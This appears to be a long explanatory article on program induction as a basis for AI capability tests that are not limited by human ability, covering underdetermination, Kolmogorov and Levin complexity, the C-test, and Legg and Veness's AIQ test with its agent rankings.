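# Program induction tasks as capability tests without a human ceiling

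## Finding a hidden function from examples

Program induction is the task of inferring a program, or at least its behaviour, from a finite sample of its inputs and outputs or from the start of its output sequence. Familiar examples are the number series in intelligence tests and the FlashFill feature of Microsoft Excel. A FlashFill user reformats a name or two by hand, and the software works out the rule and fills in the rest of the column. Researchers have studied program induction since the 1960s, and some now propose using it to test AI systems, because a computer can generate unlimited new questions, including ones too hard for any person to solve. Such a test could still measure ability beyond human level. But finite data always fit more than one program, so the test's designer has to decide which answer counts as right.

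### Three forms of the task

In the simplest form of the task, the examinee sees the start of a sequence and gives the next term. Most people shown 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 answer 32.

In a second form of the task, the solver sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must give the output for a new input. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) describes a game in which Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) and asks for P(10), where P is her hidden program. Bob passes if he answers 100, even if he cannot state the rule. In the notation of *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), a model receives n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) produced by a program p, along with a query xₙ₊₁, and must predict p(xₙ₊₁). Continuing a sequence is a special case in which the inputs are the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the query is the next position.

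In the third form, Bob instead gives Alice the program itself, "multiply the input by itself", and she can run it on any input she likes. For a machine, this can be quite a different task from the second form. *RobustFill* (2017) showed this by training neural networks both ways on FlashFill-style text tasks. One network wrote candidate programs in a small purpose-built language, and the system ran them on the examples and kept the first that reproduced every example. The other network produced the output text directly, character by character. Because it wrote no program that could be tested on the examples, the system had to accept its highest-scoring guess.

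*Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) notes that the field has competing definitions, and many authors reserve "program synthesis" for writing the program and "program induction" for merely imitating it. Chan and Cotterell (2026), however, use "program induction" for recovering the program in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*. The broad sense of "program induction" covers all three forms.

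*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024) distinguishes two standards of success. The first requires a program to reproduce every output it was built from, and the second also requires the right output on a new input. A lookup table that stores the three pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) meets the first standard but cannot give P(10). Tests therefore usually use unseen inputs. In the ARC-AGI benchmark, the examinee studies a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, then transforms a new grid in the same way.

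### Many rules for five terms

An item is one question in a test, consisting of the data shown and what the examinee must supply. Its key is the answer the test counts as correct. The item 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 seems simple. If the rule is doubling, the nth term is 2^(n−1) and the key is 32.

Joining every pair of n points on a circle with a straight line divides the disc into regions. One point leaves the disc whole, two points give 2 regions, three give 4, four give 8, five give 16, and six give 31.

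The formula for the number of regions is

R(n) = C(n, 4) + C(n, 2) + 1 = (n^4 − 6n^3 + 23n^2 − 18n + 24) / 24,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first version is easy to justify. The undivided disc is one region. Each new chord adds a region, and one more for every earlier chord that it crosses. There are C(n, 2) chords, and each set of four points produces exactly one crossing, so there are C(n, 4) crossings. For six points that makes 15 + 15 + 1. The entry *A000127* in the OEIS, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, carries the sequence on through 57, 99 and 163.

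Even the geometric rule has variants. The count of 31 assumes that no three chords meet at one point. If the six points are evenly spaced, the three longest chords all pass through the centre, one small region disappears, and the answer is 30. According to the same OEIS entry, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are also the divisors of 16, and under that rule there is no sixth term.

These are all rules that somebody might have had in mind. If that condition goes, any number will do. Let A be the sixth term one would like to see, and define

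Q(n) = R(n) + (A − 31) × (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) / 120.

At each position from 1 to 5, one bracket is zero, so Q agrees with R and gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. At position 6 the brackets multiply to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, so the fraction equals 1 and Q(6) = 31 + (A − 31) = A. ThatsMaths' *What's the Next Number?* (2022) credits a version of this trick to Carl Linderholm's humorous book *Mathematics Made Difficult* (1971) and warns that anyone who applies such logic in an IQ test may score badly. The blog post *How do I count thee?* by Online College Math Teacher recommends −14 as a next term.

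| Rule that gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Sixth term | Seventh term |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 32 | 64 |
| Regions, no three chords meeting at a point | 31 | 57 |
| Regions, points evenly spaced | 30 | 57 |
| Divisors of 16 in increasing order | none | none |
| Q with A = 32 | 32 | 63 |
| Q with A = −14 | −14 | −213 |

The fifth row shows that an examinee can give the expected answer from the wrong rule. Q with A = 32 matches doubling for the first six terms but differs at the seventh.

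Coincidences like that of the circle are common among small cases. Guy (1988) collected 35 patterns that look secure for the first few numbers, many of which later fail, and drew from them a "strong law of small numbers": "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." Longer samples can also mislead. Weisstein, in *Strong Law of Small Numbers*, gives an example from Guy's later work. Rounding e^((n−1)/2) up to a whole number for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55. These are the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each term from the third on is the sum of the two before it. But the formula then gives 91, while the next Fibonacci number is 89.

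Finite data are consistent with many programs that disagree on unseen cases, which is called underdetermination. Adding an exception to any program that fits the data, so that it returns A on the next input, produces another program that fits equally well, and there are infinitely many choices of A. A program that fits all the examples shown but gives a different answer from the key is called a rival. More data eliminate particular rivals, but infinitely many always remain.

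Asking for the program does not avoid the problem, because the examiner also faces it. Chan and Cotterell point out that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on all inputs. In practice, an examiner runs the submitted program on a sample of inputs. A program that is wrong on one input in a hundred will pass 100 random checks about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

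Chan and Cotterell make the problem solvable by adding a distribution over inputs, which determines where agreement matters, and a prior, which gives each program a probability before any data arrive. When programs are deterministic and the data contain no errors, the examples rule out the programs that fail to reproduce them and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The odds between doubling and chord regions are therefore the same after five terms as before the first, so whatever makes 32 the better answer must come from outside the data.

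### How people set a test's ceiling

Despite this defect, program induction is attractive as a basis for testing because it could replace three jobs that people do in most tests. People write the items, solve them to prove that a solution exists, and supply the results that designers use to judge difficulty. Each job ties the test to what people can do. The human ceiling is the level above which a test cannot measure because its items depend on people in one of these ways.

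Ten people attempted each environment in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The designers considered an environment for inclusion only if at least two people, working independently, completed every level the first time they saw it. Environments that failed went back to their developers for repair. This is a sensible quality check for a benchmark of tasks that people find easy, because it catches broken puzzles, but it also deliberately excludes any puzzle too hard for people.

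Calibrating a test against human performance can limit what it measures, even when nobody intends a limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, counted in the time a skilled person needs for them. The tasks that drove its original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Improving models outgrow that range. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) extends human norms well beyond any real sample of test-takers. It proposes scales for 18 kinds of capability and knowledge, on which nearly everyone succeeds at level 0 and about one person in B^5 succeeds at level 5. B is fitted to human test results, and a language model extrapolates from the people tested to the world's population. Even these scales have a limit, because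 a task that none of the world's eight billion or so people can do has no success rate by which to place it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple economic model of the problem. An item's power to distinguish the best AI models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of those models, and z, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the item has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ peaks at zero, so items that are far too easy or far too hard do not distinguish the models, because all of them pass or all of them fail. As c rises, the useful items are harder ones that only rare experts can write. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing worn-out items rises at an accelerating rate. The acceleration is an assumption of the model, but the premium they document for scarce expert judgement,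 in data on over a thousand professionals, makes it plausible.

At some point, money may not be enough to produce sound tests. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably write questions that challenge the best models, check a proposed reference answer, evaluate a whole solution, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

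A generator is a procedure that produces fresh test items, usually by sampling programs and running them. Suppose it draws the program "start at 1 and keep doubling". It runs the program for six steps, shows the first five terms, and holds back the sixth, 32, as the key. No person has to write the item or solve it, because the program that produced the data proves that at least one solution exists. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes such items as inverse problems, in which a rule is easy to run but can be very hard to recover from its results. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs, from about a million at 20 bits to about 10^18 at 60 bits. A blind search would soon become impractical, while the generator's own work would hardly grow. Fresh items also offer some protection against contamination, the leaking of test questions into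 training data.

Marro and colleagues are sceptical of generated questions because they think the approach works only in domains with formal specifications, and that making problems longer or more complex to raise their difficulty often adds ambiguity faster than challenge. The first objection doesn't apply to program induction, since a program is a formal specification. The second applies fairly well, because if the hidden rule becomes more complex while the examinee still sees five terms, another rule is more likely to be at least as good as the intended one.

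An item's difficulty depends on the shortest program that would produce the same output, not on the length of the sampled program. A sampled program of two hundred instructions may do nothing except print 1, 1, 1, 1. The shortest equivalent program has a standard definition.

### Program length and Solomonoff's prior

Any program is ultimately a string of bits, and its length is the number of bits in the string. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

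K_U(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and U is the reference machine, which is the programming language or machine chosen in advance to run the programs. The first thousand powers of two fill many pages, but one line of code can print them, so the list has low complexity. A list of a thousand numbers drawn at random from a large range generally has no description much shorter than the list.

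Which rule is shorter can depend on the machine or language. In Python, the doubling rule `2**(n-1)` takes 8 characters. The chord rule takes 33 as a polynomial, `(n**4-6*n**3+23*n**2-18*n+24)//24`, or 21 with a ready-made function for C(n, k), `comb(n,4)+comb(n,2)+1`. In a language with a single command for counting chord regions, the chord rule might be the shorter one. The theory limits the effect of this choice: for any two general-purpose machines U and V, K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c is roughly the length of a program that lets U run V's programs, and is the same for every x. This constant hardly matters for very long outputs, but for an item of five small numbers it can be far larger than the difference in length between the rules being compared.

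Kolmogorov complexity also has the practical drawback that no algorithm computes it for every x. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those never stop, and no general method can determine which ones will. Any program that produces x gives an upper bound on K(x), so a generator always has one bound, and a better search may lower it. Levin complexity, a variant that also counts running time, can in principle be computed.

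Ray Solomonoff, who began publishing on the subject in 1960, used program length to build a prior. Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, leaving out any program that merely extends another in the sum. One can picture a machine that reads its program from tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), and M(x) is the chance that the machine's output starts with x. A program ten bits longer than another carries 1/1024 of its weight. Long programs count for little, but none that fits drops out.

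Predicting the next term means comparing the weights of the possible continuations, such as M(1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32) and M(1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31) in the running example. On a machine where doubling is much the shorter rule, 32 will normally get by far the most weight, 31 a small share, and −14 a smaller one. Like K, M is not computable, so any real test must use an approximation or a substitute.

### Three uses of simplicity

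Test designers appeal to simplicity, meaning how short a program is, for three purposes, and whether it suits any of them is a separate question.

If the answer key is chosen by simplicity, the answer given by the shortest program that fits the examples counts as correct. Among the rules considered here, the shortest in Python gives 32 as the next term after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so an examinee who answered 31 would be marked wrong even if they had the circle rule in mind.

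Using simplicity to weight tasks means giving tasks generated by shorter programs more weight in the total score, for instance 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits. The answer key can then come from whichever program the generator drew. If it drew the chord rule, the key is 31, and the item counts for less than one built on doubling.

When the examinee submits a program, grading for simplicity means giving more credit to a shorter program that fits the data. If the task is to reproduce the first thousand powers of two, a program that doubles a number in a loop would score well. A program that prints all thousand numbers from a typed-out list would reproduce the data just as exactly but earn little or no credit.

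## The C-test: letter series with one defensible answer

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built the C-test (C for comprehension), an intelligence test based on program length, and Hernández-Orallo developed it further in 2000. The examinee sees the first few letters of a series and gives the next one, as in many IQ tests. The designers calculated each item's difficulty instead of estimating it from people's results, and they threw out any series that two rules of similar length would continue differently. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wrote that they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test.

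### Levin's universal search

The difficulty scale comes from a program search method that Leonid Levin described in 1973. Suppose a solver knows only the letters shown in a series, and can check a program only by running it and comparing its output with those letters. Trying programs one at a time, shortest first, fails as soon as one of them runs for ever. Levin's method runs them all in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time.

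The solver searches in rounds. In round i, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In round 13, for example, a 13-bit program gets one step, a 10-bit program gets 8 and a 7-bit program gets 64. The next round doubles these step limits and adds programs one bit longer. The search ends when a program reproduces the data.

Suppose two programs print the same series. One is 10 bits long and takes 8 steps, and the other is 7 bits long and takes 1,024 steps. The 10-bit program finishes in round 13, while the 7-bit program would not finish until round 17. The search finds the longer program first because that program runs much faster.

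In general, a program of ℓ bits that runs for τ steps finishes in round ℓ + log₂ τ, rounded up. The steps in round i add up to at most 2^i × Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over all programs. If no program is the beginning of another, that sum cannot exceed 1 (Kraft's inequality), so the round costs at most 2^i steps. All the earlier rounds together cost less than another 2^i. The whole search therefore takes less than four times 2^ℓ × τ steps, and the logarithm of 2^ℓ × τ is ℓ + log₂ τ. Levin complexity is the smallest value of this sum among the programs that produce the output:

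Kt_U(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) : U(p) = x }.

If no other program does better, Kt in the example is 13. Each additional unit of Kt doubles the search work, whether it comes from an extra bit of program or a doubling of the running time.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because a search can abandon each program after a limited number of steps. Once one program has a score of 13, a 9-bit program can beat it only by finishing in fewer than 16 steps. Kt still depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines shifts Kt by no more than a constant only if the two machines can simulate each other in linear time. A machine ten times slower adds about 3.3 bits to every item. A machine that squares the running time doubles the logarithm of that time, which adds more to some items than to others.

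### Building items and rejecting rivals

The C-test's reference machine was a toy computer with a very small instruction set. The designers enumerated its programs and kept the shortest one they found for each series. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe the resulting complexity of a series as basically the number of instructions in that program.

The designers then checked for rival rules. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo illustrates this step with the series a, b, b, c, c. One rule writes the nth letter of the alphabet n times, so the sixth letter is c. Another writes a once and every later letter twice, so the sixth letter is d. The two programs have similar lengths, so the series is unusable in this form. A longer extract can rule out the second rule. If the examinee sees a, b, b, c, c, c, d, d, d, d, e, only the first of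 the two rules fits, and it predicts another e.

The series a, b, c, a passes the check, although more than one rule fits it. The three letters might repeat, or each run might go one letter further than the last, as in a, b, c, a, b, c, d. Both rules give b as the next letter and first differ at the seventh letter. An item is unquestionable if every program about as short as the best one gives the same continuation. The C-test asks only for the next letter, so the later difference does not disqualify the series.

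The C-test takes the simplest rule's answer as correct, but uses a series only if that rule is clearly simpler than the alternatives. The number series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 would qualify only on a reference machine that made the chord rule appreciably longer than doubling. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give two reasons for requiring a margin. Under Solomonoff's prior, two rules of similar complexity have similar probabilities, which leaves the correct answer in doubt. If the difference in complexity is small, a different reference machine might also change which rule is simpler. They say the margin reduces both problems but doesn't fully solve either.

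*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) reproduces three items from the test. Each rule in the last column is one way to reach the correct answer and may differ from the machine's own program.

| Series shown | Complexity | Key | A rule that gives the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j | 9 | m | Move on three letters each time |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | 12 | g | Alternate between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g |
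| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | 14 | d | After c, a, repeat the block b, d, b, c, moving it on one letter each time |

In the last item, only four of the ten letters, the second block c, e, c, d, confirm the rule. A person who finds the rule can hardly be sure that no equally short rule gives a different answer. Enumerating the programs provides that assurance, but it is the part of making the test that takes the most computation. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, quotes a criticism by Shane Legg and Joel Veness that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs. If each extra symbol multiplies the number of programs by the same factor, that factor is between six and seven, and a 20-symbol program would take more than ten thousand times as long.

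Hernández-Orallo replies that designers can do this work once, before anyone sits the test, and that psychometricians also spend most of their effort on finding good items. That defence is fair for a test of people but weaker for a test meant to measure abilities beyond the human level, because the examiner's computing power then limits how hard the items can be. Drawing and running a 40-symbol program is easy, but the C-test's designers would also have to search for shorter programs and rival programs. The 2026 successor to the C-test replaces the enumeration with a search guided by a language model.

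### Trials on people

The items given to people ranged in complexity from 7 to 14. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, items below 7 looked trivial and items above 14 were a challenge even for the designers. Human ability therefore determined which part of the scale they used, although they did not use it to calculate the scale.

The designers combined the results by multiplying the share of correct answers at each complexity h by h^e and adding up the products. With e = 0 all levels count equally, and with e = 1 success at complexity 14 counts twice as much as success at 7. Any positive e favours the complex items, which is the opposite of giving more weight to tasks with short programs.

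People did worse as complexity rose. Hernández-Orallo observes in his 2014 note that the lowest and highest of the eight levels did little to separate the participants, presumably because nearly everyone solved the items at complexity 7 and hardly anyone solved those at 14. The designers had calculated the complexities without any human results, so this is decent evidence that Kt tracks what people find difficult. But it covers only eight neighbouring levels and cannot show that an item of complexity 40 is harder for a machine than one of complexity 30.

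The participants also took conventional IQ tests, and their scores on the two kinds of test were correlated. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the correlation high but give no coefficient. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the experimental procedure as amateur and concede that results on many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. Some correlation was to be expected, because IQ tests often contain letter series.

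### A small program that passes IQ tests

The designers planned to give the C-test to machines too, but a student project upset the plan. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a Perl program of about 960 lines. A small change in the format of a question could make it fail. For a series, it checked a short list of patterns, including arithmetic and geometric progressions, powers and Fibonacci sequences, and calculated the next term from whichever pattern fitted. The list also included hybrids such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each new term is the sum of the previous two plus 2.

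The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others. It had the most trouble with tests that relied on general knowledge and language. People also helped the program by reformatting most of the questions by hand, and when it could not handle a multiple-choice question with n options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing.

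The C-test was not among the twelve, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later reported that the program could solve some highly complex C-test items and score slightly better than people overall. They call this result a "fatal torpedo" for their research plan but give no breakdown of it.

An item's Kt complexity bounds how long a universal search takes to solve it when the search starts with no information about which rules are likely. A specialised program can be much quicker. Sanghi's program had the likely rules built in, so it could skip most of the search. To continue a, d, g, j, it only needed to detect a constant difference.

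Dowe, who had helped raise the objection, also co-wrote the reply. He and Hernández-Orallo maintain that the program's success leaves the mathematical link between series problems and inductive inference intact, but they give up the idea that such a test is enough to judge an unknown machine. Designers of an IQ test can assume that a person has many abilities, whereas a machine may have only a few routines for solving series. They also reject keeping only the questions that current programs fail. Such a test would resemble a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from software, and designers would have to replace it whenever the software improved. They want tests that rely on fewer assumptions about the examinee and derive difficulty from theory.

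The C-test fares somewhat better as a test of program induction alone. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with program length, so a fixed list of patterns should cover a shrinking share of them as complexity rises. But the test stopped at complexity 14, and up to that point a list written by a student was apparently enough to match human performance.

### Difficulty as the complexity of the solution

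Legg and Hutter also complained that the C-test is passive, because the examinee watches a series and predicts but never chooses actions that affect what happens next. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore turned to interactive tasks, in which an examinee acts on an environment and receives rewards.

In a letter series, the shortest program that generates the letters is both the task and the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. In an interactive task, the environment and the solution can differ in complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and earns a banana by pressing whichever of three buttons matches that cell. In their version the ball's position is random. If an intricate million-bit program moved the ball instead, the environment would be very complex, but the chimpanzee could win every time by pressing the matching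 button.

In the 2014 note and the 2015 paper, Hernández-Orallo therefore defines difficulty by the complexity of the solution. A policy π is a program that chooses the examinee's actions, L(π) is its length in bits, and R(π, μ) is its score, between 0 and 1, on task μ. The difficulty of the task is the length of the shortest policy that does well enough:

h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }.

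E denotes the average over any randomness, and ε is a small tolerance. Without this tolerance, a tiny flaw would disqualify an excellent policy, and the difficulty would depend on the shortest perfect policy.

Under this definition, an 80-bit policy cannot succeed on a task of difficulty above 80, because its success would show that the difficulty was 80 or less. Every examinee's success rate therefore reaches zero at some level, so a tester can add up the rates across all levels without giving harder tasks progressively smaller weights.

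A hard game can count as easy if difficulty is measured by program length alone, because a short program may solve it by trying every possible line of play, though only after an astronomical number of steps. Adding the logarithm of the number of steps, as in Kt, makes the game count as hard again. But a short, slow policy can then succeed at any level of difficulty, so the guarantee holds only if the tester also limits running time.

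Even with a time limit, the guarantee offers little protection against specialised programs. Hernández-Orallo suggests a maximum difficulty of 200 bits would be more than enough for a practical test. Assuming 30 characters a line, Sanghi's 960 lines of Perl come to about 230,000 bits, so the guarantee would not rule out the program's success on any item.

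## The AIQ test: weighting tasks by simplicity

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test, which avoids the C-test's long search for the shortest program behind each item. The AIQ test draws programs at random and lets an AI agent interact with each one. Short programs come up more often, so they count for more in the average score. The test approximates a theoretical measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007.

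### The universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action, which may affect later observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, but a player who notices that the coins are biased should change the guess.

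The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose rewards can never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The weights have to decline in some way, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter make the weight fall as complexity rises because they want the measure to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" For the first twelve rounds, the player wins the note by answering yes. Yes is then the sensible answer in round 13, but in this game anyone who gives it is shot.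 A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

Two environments fit the first twelve rounds, one in which saying yes always earns a note and one with the fatal exception. Suppose the exception takes ten more bits to describe and each note is worth 1/20. Saying yes in round 13 gains 0.05 in the simple environment. In the other it loses the seven later notes, worth 0.35, but that environment has 1/1024 of the simple one's weight. A player who says yes therefore scores higher on the measure, despite dying in the second environment.

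A specialist scores badly on this measure. The chess computer Deep Blue did very well in one environment with a small weight and could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which action has earned the best reward after each observation. AIXI gets the highest possible score. This theoretical agent considers every computable environment, weights each by 2^(−K) and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable.

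The definition doesn't refer to human performance. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used small environments of three, six or nine states, provides a little evidence for this. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better on it than a simple learning algorithm.

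### Sampling environments from random programs

Choosing the bits of a program at random gives a program of ℓ bits probability 2^(−ℓ), as in Solomonoff's prior, so a plain average over N sampled programs does the weighting automatically:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V̂(π, pᵢ),

where V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that the agent actually earned in one trial with program pᵢ. Multiplying by 2^(−ℓ) as well would count the preference for short programs twice. Sampling also gives an environment weight for every program that produces it, while the formula for Υ considers only the shortest.

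Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight one-character instructions, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. They added a ninth instruction, `%`, which writes a random symbol in the current cell. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's actions from an input tape, and it writes a reward and then an observation. The standard version has five symbols, and the test converts the reward symbol to a number between −100 and +100.

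One of the shortest environments is `,.`, which reads the agent's latest action and writes it as the reward. If the actions are numbered 0 to 4, action 0 earns −100 and action 4 earns +100. An agent that tries every action soon finds the best one.

Because some random programs never stop, the test allows 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discards any program that exceeds the limit. If a program tries to write more than its reward and observation, the test ends its turn, which prevents many endless loops. With this rule, about 90 per cent of programs stay within the limit. Legg and Veness also deleted code that does nothing, such as `+-` or `><`, and discarded programs that lacked either a read or a write instruction.

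These rules exclude any environment that needs a long computation, even if its program is short. Raising the time limit had no measurable effect on the results, but this was tested only with agents from 2011.

The theoretical measure caps the total reward at 1, but nobody can tell in general whether a program will exceed that cap. Legg and Veness considered discounting later rewards instead, but this would give the least weight to the agent's performance at the end of a trial, after it had learned the most. They chose fixed-length trials in which every cycle counts equally.

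One more random bit in each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all its rewards. With the sign reversed, `,.` pays +100 for action 0 and −100 for action 4. An agent that always chooses 4 gets +100 each time in one version and −100 in the other, so its average is zero. So is the average of any agent that ignores its rewards, including one that acts at random. An environment that pays +100 whatever the agent does also averages zero over the two versions, so no agent gains points from it.

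Random sampling is slow to give precise scores, and Legg and Veness used several methods to speed it up:

- They ran each program with both signs, so that luck in one trial partly cancelled luck in the other. For most agents the gain in efficiency was less than 1.5 times.
- They sorted programs into groups by length and by patterns of symbols, then sampled most heavily where scores varied most. A group that makes up a share P of all programs, with standard deviation σ, should receive samples in proportion to P × σ. The final score still weights each group's average by P. This made the test about four times as efficient.
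- To compare two agents, they gave both the same programs. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), which shrinks when the two agents find the same environments easy.

The procedure takes far less computation than the C-test's enumeration of programs, but it gives only an upper bound on each environment's complexity.

### Earning rewards without identifying the program

Unlike the passive C-test, the AIQ test requires exploration. Much of the data depends on the agent's actions, so an agent that never tries action 4 never learns what reward it gives.

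The AIQ test also needs no answer key, because the sampled program determines the rewards. An agent that has inferred a different program earns just as much until the difference between the two programs affects its reward. Underdetermination can therefore reduce the agent's reward, but the examiner never has to choose between two defensible answers.

An AIQ score is only indirect evidence of program induction. An agent can do well after learning just the part of a program that affects its rewards. It can also infer the whole program and still lose reward because it explored for too long or planned badly.

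### How the agents ranked

Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some credit for a later reward.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
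- MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures.

They ran 10,000 samples in each test, except those of MC-AIXI, which was much slower. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order of the list, as they had expected. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter trials, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn, and they could not find settings that fixed this. Giving it more simulations per decision consistently raised its score.

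This is fair evidence that the test measures something sensible, although the check was easy because the designers could guess the order of the six agents in advance. Ondřej Vadinský of the University of Economics in Prague later repeated the experiments with new samples. His *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016) reports the same order in the standard version. The four simple learners scored within 1.5 points of their original results. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in the shortest trials and 4.3 points lower in the longest, but the original settings were unknown.

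MC-AIXI's score depends heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of the agent. In trials of 100,000 cycles, configurations that looked only one step ahead averaged about 40 points, and those that looked further averaged about 49.

Legg and Veness had found much the same ranking with 2, 10 or 20 symbols as with 5, but Vadinský found that the order changed. The larger choice of actions especially hurt MC-AIXI's performance. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too closely tuned to five symbols. The choice of reference machine is a problem for any measure of this kind.

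*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that the test seems reliable but that the differences between agents are small, perhaps because its environments are not complex enough. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) used a patched version of the BF machine to test two newer methods that train neural networks by reinforcement learning. With enough training, both reached a maximum score comparable to that of classical Q-learning. Either the newer methods have no advantage in such small environments, or the test has little ability to detect one. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) added another neural-network method. All these agents are reinforcement learners and differ greatly from today's large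 language models.

### Little room at the top

The highest attainable AIQ is unknown, but it must be below 100. The program `,%.` reads the agent's action, overwrites it with a random symbol and outputs that symbol as the reward, so no agent can have an expected reward above zero. Vadinský lists programs like this among the types that future versions of the test should identify.

Even if every environment were winnable, weighting by simplicity would squeeze the best agents together. In a toy version, let all the tasks of length ℓ bits together carry weight 2^(−ℓ), for ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weights add up to 1. An agent that solves everything up to n bits and nothing beyond scores

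1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−n) = 1 − 2^(−n).

| Longest tasks solved | Score weighted by simplicity | Score with one point per level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.999 | 10 |
| 20 bits | 0.999999 | 20 |
| 30 bits | 0.999999999 | 30 |

The 20-bit agent can solve tasks from a range with about a thousand times as many possible programs as the 10-bit agent's range, yet its score is less than 0.001 higher. In a plain random sample, only about one task in a thousand would distinguish the two agents, so a test of 10,000 tasks would include about ten such tasks. Only one task in a million distinguishes the 20-bit agent from the 30-bit agent, so a test of the same size would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one.

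If scores were exact, a logarithm could spread them out again, since −log₂(1 − score) gives 10, 20 and 30. But small failures on easy tasks would outweigh success on much harder ones. If the 20-bit agent earns only 99 per cent of the available reward on the one-bit tasks, perhaps because it spends some time exploring, it loses 0.005 and falls below the 10-bit agent.

The actual AIQ test is less extreme than this. Legg and Veness found that programs of 20 symbols or more still have a substantial share of the weight, and that programs of 10 symbols or fewer have almost 40 per cent. They found many of the environments "quite incomprehensible" by the time programs reached 30 symbols, so the test can score agents on tasks its designers do not understand.

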